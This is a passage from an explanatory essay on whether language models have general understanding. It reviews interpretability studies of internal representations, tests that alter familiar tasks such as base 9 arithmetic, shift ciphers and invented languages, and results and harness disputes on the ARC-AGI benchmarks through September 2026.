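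Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on a single neuron that tracked dates in the smallest version of the model. When they held it at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. So the model uses some of this information, although testing one neuron gives little evidence about the whole map. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later fitted curves instead of straight lines to representations of time and space in the same small version, but this was also a probing result. Even a perfect map would only record where things are, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't claim to have found a model of how the world changes.

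### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

Knowing what can happen is closer to having a model of the world's rules. Chilling a drink with ice is likely, with snow unlikely and with fire impossible, while chilling it with yesterday is nonsense. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions in several families of open models. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for the other, and averaged the differences:

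$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further in the direction of $\bar v$.

In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability, and sometimes much better. The comparison matters because a model already assigns every sentence a probability, and impossible events should make improbable sentences, so it might not need a separate direction for impossibility. The vectors also did at least as well on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. The vectors for impossibility came from violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and were also tested on biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. These results are hard to explain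 by word associations alone.

The vectors also reflected human uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues fitted a small statistical model to predict people's judgements from positions along the vectors, then used it to predict judgements for scenarios they had left out. They did the same with sentence probability as the input. These are some of their results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model.

| Scenario | People who called it possible | Prediction from vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
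|---|---|---|---|
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

As models grew or had more training, they separated nonsense from the other categories first and the impossible from the unlikely last. Young children also find that last distinction hard. However, these results mainly show what a researcher can read from the activations. Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to steer a model's text, but they call that evidence preliminary.

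### One representation, many uses

If general understanding comes from shared world models, changing one representation should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Anthropic's models. They started from global workspace theory, according to which the brain's specialised processes share information through a common store of limited size. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

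Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in that layer's activations on the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives, for instance, a "spider" direction. Moving the activations that way makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

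Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the network. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number of legs, and that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain a little of "8".

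Next they made the same kind of swap in 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials, the swap put the correct answer for the new word first 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. That answer had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, so chance can't explain the results. Swapping countries worked best, while swapping number words worked badly. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens doesn't find the directions the model uses for them.

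A stranger task gives better evidence about unfamiliar uses. The model had to give the first letter of the word for the number of characters in a line of text, a question few people have ever answered in writing. For a line of 46 characters it answered F, and after the researchers changed the forties to sixties internally, it answered S. When the model only had to continue the text and break its lines at the usual width, no numbers appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect. So the model puts the count into the shared format when a question requires it, but doesn't need it there for a routine use.

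This is the best evidence in large models for the shared representations that the general-understanding reading predicts, but it also weakens an argument for that reading. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, barely changed. A model can therefore do well on a broad exam while relying little on the representations it uses to combine facts. Removing the directions also hurt performance on school mathematics less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

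Anthropic studied its own models, and outsiders can't repeat these interventions without access to the weights. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny was useful because they helped to develop the workspace theory, but they didn't replicate the study.

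### Addition by overlapping rules

The clearest evidence of patchwork comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with its activations from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how the answer's probability changed. In Llama3-8B, the components that mattered accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each layer of the second half of the network were enough to produce the answers.

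Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 percent of the important neurons to a simple rule of a recognisable type. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less.

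An invented example with rules of this sort shows how they can add 47 and 38. Suppose three rules respond, and each gives one point to every answer it allows:

| Possible answer | First number 40–49, second 30–39: sum is 70–88 | First number 45–54, second 35–44: sum is 80–98 | Last digits 7 and 8: sum ends in 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 84 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
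| 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 85 gets three points. The school method adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. Instead of carrying, the three rules use two rough estimates that overlap closely enough to exclude 75 and 95.

If the rule in the middle doesn't activate, 75 and 85 tie. Llama3-8B's actual errors looked more like this kind of failure than like a shortage of rules. On average, the problems it got wrong had more relevant rule neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

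### Whether shortcuts count against understanding

People use shortcuts in arithmetic too. The school method relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and a shopper may check a bill by rough estimate. So understanding must allow for some memorisation. The important difference is how widely a method applies, and overlapping ranges for two-digit sums don't help with nine-digit ones.

By that standard, these models handle small sums well enough to be useful but lack the general rule for addition. Neural networks may still be able to learn such a rule. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add numbers digit by digit and verified its whole procedure, including the rare cases. By contrast, Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't just line up the digits in columns.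 Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

The rules for different operations also share some neurons. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, and the rest also served at least one other. A model can also use a patchwork method for single sums and still reason in a more orderly way from one to the next. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by intervention. The sequence follows the rules of algebra, even if the model does each step with something like the overlapping ranges.

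### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking states and predicting how they change is not enough for human-level understanding. In their view, finding a world model in an AI system wouldn't establish that the system understands, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

One example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When someone sets it to test 641, one domino never falls. A simulation of the dominoes can trace this back through every neighbour that also failed to fall. But a person would want the explanation that 641 is prime, which no list of fallen and standing dominoes contains.

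Their other cases come from mathematics and physics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Someone can picture Niels Bohr's atom, with electrons jumping between fixed orbits, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi, following Karl Popper, say that this person doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

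One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea impossible to refute, since anyone can rescue it by adding whatever state is missing. Their complaint would be fair if philosophers could add states freely, but in a real network researchers have to find them. Suppose researchers located a representation of "prime" in a model of the domino computer, changed it to "divisible", and saw the predictions for the distant dominoes change accordingly. The abstract state would then be supported by a test that could have failed. The spider experiment is a simple test of this kind.

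Poincaré's demand is harder to meet. A model can produce a good outline of a famous proof because mathematicians have published outlines of it, so the outline is weak evidence that the model meets the demand. A better test would be to ask the model which steps still hold when one assumption of the theorem changes. This test requires more than having a world model, but it fits the requirement that a system use its world model on unfamiliar tasks.

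### How far internal evidence reaches

Internal analysis can establish how a model reached a particular answer, which test scores cannot do. Extending the result to other answers is much harder. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a new task will use the shared representations, so results on countries and spiders don't show how a model handles contract law.

Failing to find a representation is even weaker evidence. The Jacobian lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and the directions it picks out account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations. It also shows concepts without the relations between them. It may show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not that spiders have eight legs. A world model consists largely of such relations, so the lens could miss its most important part.

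The tools are also biased towards what researchers already know how to describe. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and dividing a more unified method into such patterns might make it look like a collection of fragments. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of another production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, follows the steps in a replacement model. Because this model only approximates parts of the original, using components that are easier to interpret, any circuit found in it still has to be checked in the original.

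None of these methods shows by itself that a representation will still work on unfamiliar problems. To test that, researchers have to change the problem and the activations in the same test. They could invent a game in which a country's score is the number of letters in its capital, then replace the model's internal representation of France with that of China. If the answer changed from 5 (Paris) to 7 (Beijing), the model would be using its knowledge of countries under a rule it had just been given.

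## Familiar tasks altered and languages invented for the test

Experimenters can take a task that language models do well and alter its wording or one of its conventions while keeping the underlying problem the same. Unlike changing a representation inside a network, this doesn't require access to the model's weights. Performance should fall only slightly if models have a general understanding, and much more if they have learned many separate skills.

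Addition in base 9 is a clear example. The digits stop at 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 27 + 45, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the last digit is 3 and 1 is carried. The next column is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 73. Someone who understands carrying only has to replace ten with nine, while someone relying on memory of familiar sums would give the base 10 answer, 72.

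The experimenter also has to choose the numbers carefully. The sum 12 + 34 is 46 in both base 9 and base 10, because no column reaches nine. About a quarter of random two-digit sums are like this, and a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would get them right.

### One convention changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under a set of conditions, such as the number base. Ordinary tests use new inputs under the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues changed the conditions in eleven tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude, and Google's PaLM-2. The altered tasks included addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and logic problems with premises that contradict common sense.

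In one chess test, researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, then asked language models whether a four-move opening was legal. White often begins an ordinary game by moving a knight to f3. After the swap, neither of White's knights can reach f3 on the first move, so an opening that starts this way is illegal.

A model might fail only because it hasn't understood the new convention. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each altered task, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20) or where the knights start. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. On arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

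Most scores on the altered tasks were still better than chance, and models that did well on an original task usually did better than other models on its altered version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

The models did better on altered tasks when the altered version was itself common. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. GPT-4 also placed chords on a retuned guitar most accurately when the tuning was a popular alternative. Similarly, GPT-J multiplied more accurately when the numbers appeared more often in its training text. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 9 and base 10 but did not close it.

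### Answers that are unlikely as text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, derived their tests from the training objective. (Autoregression is the prediction of each word from the words before it.) A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

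The first factor on the right is how well the answer fits the question, and the second is how common the answer is as a piece of text. When a task has only one correct answer, the first factor alone should determine which answer the network gives. But a network's estimates are never exact, so the second can change the result.

One of the eleven tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, the codes for "chanted" and "changed" differ by one letter. Suppose a model's reading of the code favours "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed" is 30 times more likely given the rest of the sentence. Together, these odds favour "changed" by 3 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake, writing "changed" when it decoded a sentence about names that people "chanted for security reasons".

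These are some of GPT-4's results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Answer is likely text | Answer is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and fewer than 3 percent for each of the other 22. It decoded one message about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it too was especially accurate at 13.

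McCoy and colleagues asked for answers without intermediate steps, and they claim only that some cases are harder for models than others. They later tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100 percent of the time and from the second letters 99.9 percent. GPT-4 and the other earlier models had been much worse with second letters.

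The gap between familiar and altered tasks returned on harder items. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. On shift ciphers, it was equally accurate with shifts of 12 and 13 when the messages were likely, but less accurate with 12 when they were less likely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters.

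The effect of answer probability did not shrink. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

This model dates from September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do, but they show that one step in training nearly removed one weakness and left another in place. The retest didn't include number bases or chess. However, changing from 13 places to 12 resembles changing from base 10 to base 9, and o1 handled the first change well, so newer models may not fail in base 9 as GPT-4 did.

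### Word problems with new numbers

School word problems allow a smaller change. Suppose a problem asks how many posters a printer makes in 3 hours at 14 an hour. An experimenter can change the 14 to 17, or add that 6 of the posters are blue. If only the colour is added, the answer is still 42. A model that subtracts the 6 and answers 36 has probably learned that such problems use every number they mention.

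In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues made both kinds of change to GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues cite the result in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) as evidence that controlled changes to the questions can lower high benchmark scores.

The gap on problems with new numbers has probably shrunk since 2024, because developers can easily generate such problems in bulk for training. A smaller gap would be little evidence of how well models handle changes nobody anticipated.

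### Languages with stated rules

Zimmerman and colleagues invented languages in which familiar word patterns would usually lead to a wrong answer. They described the rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Qwen3 and a version of Llama-3 that had only been pretrained. They ran Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its step-by-step thinking switched on and off. Each model produced 50 answers to each task.

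The first group of tasks tested whether models merely repeat what is in the prompt. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF and PX, described a possible language built from them, and then asked for a story in English. A third gave the same list but asked for a story in that language. The table shows the percentage of letter pairs that were rare in the median story, after the researchers removed surrounding text such as repeated instructions.

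| Model | No list, English story | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 57 |
| OLMo-2 | 0 | 0.6 | 71 |
| Qwen3 with thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 63 |

The list slightly affected the English stories, but the instruction to use it had a much larger effect. For Llama-3, the difference between the second and third prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. This test is the easiest to pass without much understanding, since web text contains many requests to write in a particular language.

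In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with the ending "-qw". A sentence might read "The dog barked singqw at the postman". A second version of the prompt also said that the extra verb should feel random and be unrelated to the original one. Words in the same clause are usually related, so this instruction goes against a strong pattern in ordinary text. Every model, including Llama-3, chose less closely related verbs under the second prompt, although some models marked the added verbs more reliably than others.

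The third group consisted of translations, including one between two invented languages, A and B. In A, the verb comes last, and the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future. In B, the verb comes before the object, and the same endings mark the future, past and present. The first sentence to translate is "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyazkqw", which means that Mary spoke to her mother.

1. The verb's root, "gjyqazk", stays the same. Its ending means the past in A, so it has to become -jx in B, giving "gjyqazkjx". If a model copies -qw, the sentence means that Mary will speak.
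2. B expresses family relationships through time. The prompt explains that John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John". A mother is therefore "she-before-Mary", which B writes as "pxmqiMary".
3. The verb moves in front of the object, so the answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary".

All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were, but a model could achieve that just by copying "Mary" and the verb roots from the question. Exact matches are much better evidence, and Qwen3 with thinking produced some.

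The other translation, from English into digits and punctuation, left no opportunity to copy. The prompt wrote the digits as words. Three stands for a pronoun, five makes it female and four makes it possessive, so "his" is 34 and "her" is 354. Five also marks the past tense, and zero replaces the space. The sentences to translate were "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad."

Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct one. Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had 0. No model was reliable on either translation.

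### What the invented languages rule out

Zimmerman and colleagues reject the view that models only track which tokens tend to occur together and similar surface patterns. They call this view the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis and note that it is often what people mean by "parrot", whatever the original paper claimed. They argue that each group of tasks removes a different shortcut: repeating the prompt, choosing related words, and producing text that merely looks like an invented language. A correct translation preserves who did what to whom while changing almost every visible symbol, so the model must have used the meaning of the instructions.

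They also searched eight large text collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, looking for signs that the tasks had appeared in the models' training data. Only one phrase turned up, in unrelated documents about embroidery files and email links. A program that predicts the next token only by matching strings in those collections almost never continued the translation prompts correctly.

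The argument needs only some clear successes, and Qwen3's exact translations are hard to explain any other way. But they refute only the crude form of the many-skills reading, since a model might still combine separate skills for changing endings, reordering words and substituting symbols. The results also fit the limit on extrapolation that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose, because the prompt supplies nearly every rule. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to show reasoning or human-like understanding.

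They suspect that many benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are supposed to measure, because models that score well on standard ones did very badly on the invented languages. OLMo-2 gets 87.6 percent on GSM8K, yet its typical answer to the digit translation had nothing in common with the correct one.

This comparison only weakly supports the suspicion, though the suspicion may be right. The digit translation requires a model to apply about 17 instructions at once, so a model could reason well about school mathematics and still fail at the translation. Altering the benchmark's own questions, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, tests the suspicion more directly.

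### People, faulty items and unequal difficulty

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, but neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested people on the same items. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt given enough time. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same pairs of original and altered tasks, with plenty of time, and comparing how much each group's performance drops. It would be especially useful to know whether people who have never used either base do better in base 8 than in base 9, as the models did.

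An altered version of a task may also be harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an additional symbol. A shift of 12 may likewise be harder than a shift of 13. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result, while a model that moves 12 places the wrong way gets every letter wrong. Comparing shifts of 3 and 4 avoids this problem because direction matters for both. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with a shift of 3 but under 3 percent with a shift of 4. The popularity of a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, can explain that difference, while difficulty can't.

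Some altered questions are faulty. If the added clause in the printer problem says that 6 posters are smudged, a sensible person might leave those out of the count and answer 36. Zimmerman and colleagues note that their reference translations may not be the only valid ones, so their scoring could penalise a correct answer. Experimenters can reduce these errors by having several careful people solve each altered item first, dropping the items they disagree about, and accepting every defensible answer.

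### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

A model may have learned a rule and still make mistakes when applying it. Linguists call knowledge of a rule competence and its use performance. A model that decodes each letter correctly 98.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, decodes a 50-letter message without error only 47 percent of the time.

That is also o1's score on the least likely messages, 47 percent. Its higher score on likely messages, 92 percent, doesn't prove that it lacks the rule either, because it can use context to correct slips. Anyone who decodes "building a brifge" will correct it to "bridge", but context is little help with a shuffled test sentence such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To get from 47 to 92 percent, o1 would need to correct about 85 percent of the messages that contained a slip. Correcting toward likely words also causes errors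 when the right word is a surprising one, as with "chanted".

The type of error can reveal more than the score. Someone who knows the rule but misreads a few letters ends up with a slightly garbled sentence about a professor, whereas GPT-4 produced a quotation from Hamlet.

The digit translation provides a more direct comparison, because Qwen3 had the same weights and instructions with and without thinking. Its median score was 0.65 with thinking and no more than 0.06 without it. Writing out intermediate steps let the network use what it had already learned about following such rules. A low score without thinking is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a rule, and many of the failures from 2023 come from models that answered directly. However, asking for steps doesn't always remove the advantage of familiar cases. GPT-4 decoded ciphers much better when it wrote out its steps, but it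 still did better with common shifts and likely messages.

Experimenters could distinguish learning the cipher's rule from applying it by testing models on strings of random letters, where context can't help them correct mistakes. A model that has learned the general rule should then do about equally well with shifts of 3 and 4. Experimenters could also ask the model to write a program that decodes any shift, then run it on new messages. If the program works but the model can't decode the messages itself, the model has the rule in a usable form but needs help applying it.

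## Puzzles and games designed to be new

An altered task still resembles the original, so a model may solve it using what it learned from the familiar version. Since 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet has been trying to build tests from problems that have no familiar version.

### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce the skill by supplying enough training data. He described a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that move. With enough stored situations, it can play any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it gets no better at learning other games. Developers can also produce skill by writing prior knowledge into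 the program. Chollet's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}},$$

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are what the system already knows about the task at the start. Experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Only relevant information counts, so a language model's trillions of training tokens lower its result on a task only to the extent that they help with that task.

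Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task's solution differs from the shortest program that fits the practice examples. Suppose a learner has to label numbers, and the examples show that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be true, this rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known number succeeds.

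Chollet expresses difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and both have priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3, difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the second needs experience of 0.6, the result is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

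No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real system. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises doubts about whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, and Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. His definition comes close to generality in the sense used here but tells us less about understanding, since a doctor who learned slowly may still understand medicine well.

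### From grids to games

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker typically sees about three examples, each pairing a starting grid with a finished one, then gets a new starting grid and has to produce the finished one exactly. Each puzzle has its own rule. In one, the starting grid contains a red obstacle and the start of a diagonal line, and in the finished grid the line continues until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The puzzles avoid language and facts about the world. They require only small numbers, simple geometry and knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist.

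ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one puzzle that includes coloured rectangles with holes. The solver has to discover that the rectangles are a key, and then give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

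The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a reasonably efficient human newcomer finishes a level in $h$ actions and a model takes $a$, the model scores about

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small allowance for beating the human. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, matching the human on the first three and then getting stuck earns 40 percent.

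The claim that humans solve 100 percent of these tests does not describe a typical person. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished, so every game can be solved by some people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. On ARC-AGI-2, at least two people solved every puzzle, but people correctly completed only 66 percent of the grids they attempted. On the original test's hidden puzzles, two early testers scored 97 and 98 percent.

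### The record to September 2026

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from about 20 to 34 percent. Scores rose much more once systems began to adapt to each puzzle as they worked on it, by searching, reasoning at length or briefly retraining on the examples. The table lists some of the main results.

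| Test | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 88 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
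| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9 |

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that pretraining alone teaches a model to retrieve and blend patterns from its training data, and reports that models with only pretraining still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that more text alone produces general ability. But reasoning models start from pretrained networks, and working at length may let them use abilities they gained in pretraining. So these poor scores don't show that models learned nothing general from text.

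### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, tested Astra on the same hidden games with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets long.

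In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

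Researchers at Duke University built a less neutral harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0 with or without it. The human designers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

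The standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a huge gain over Sol.

The 99.9 percent is probably more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's settings contain no hints about the games, and a person who forgot the reasoning behind every move would play badly too. However, ARC Prize takes roughly the view that deciding what to write down is part of coping with a new task, and it expects a future system with human-level generality to succeed with the standard harness as well.

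The standard score is also too erratic to be a good measure of ability. Astra got 17.5 percent with reasoning effort set to "low" and 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of effort, including none.

Better memory settings might have raised earlier scores too. TNW reports that Opus 5 completed every level with a harness from Nvidia, and Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims 99.95 percent for the same model with its own harness. These claims warrant caution, because a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100 percent on the public games. But if the results hold up on hidden games, some of the apparent progress between July and September came from better ways of running the models.

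### Search, practice or transfer

Heavy computation explains part of the early progress. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and the competition's entries together solved 49 percent of the hidden puzzles, mostly with variations of that method. Chollet and colleagues conclude that brute force may be able to solve nearly half the puzzles. The preview of o3 scored 76 percent at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88 percent at about $20,000 per puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system making repeated calls to GPT-5.2 scored 72.9 percent on the second version at $39 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro alone scored 54.2 percent at $16 per puzzle.

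These costs soon fell. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one search system that cost around 400 dollars per puzzle and a later one that scored 77.1 percent for under 3 dollars per puzzle. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 Sol had scored over 90 percent on both grid tests at negligible cost. Expensive search can't explain that result, but success at low cost doesn't establish general ability either, because a model that has practised on many similar puzzles needs less search.

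The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that such practice has happened, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Millions of these puzzles could cover most of the rules a hidden puzzle might use. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grid as numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the test's colour code.

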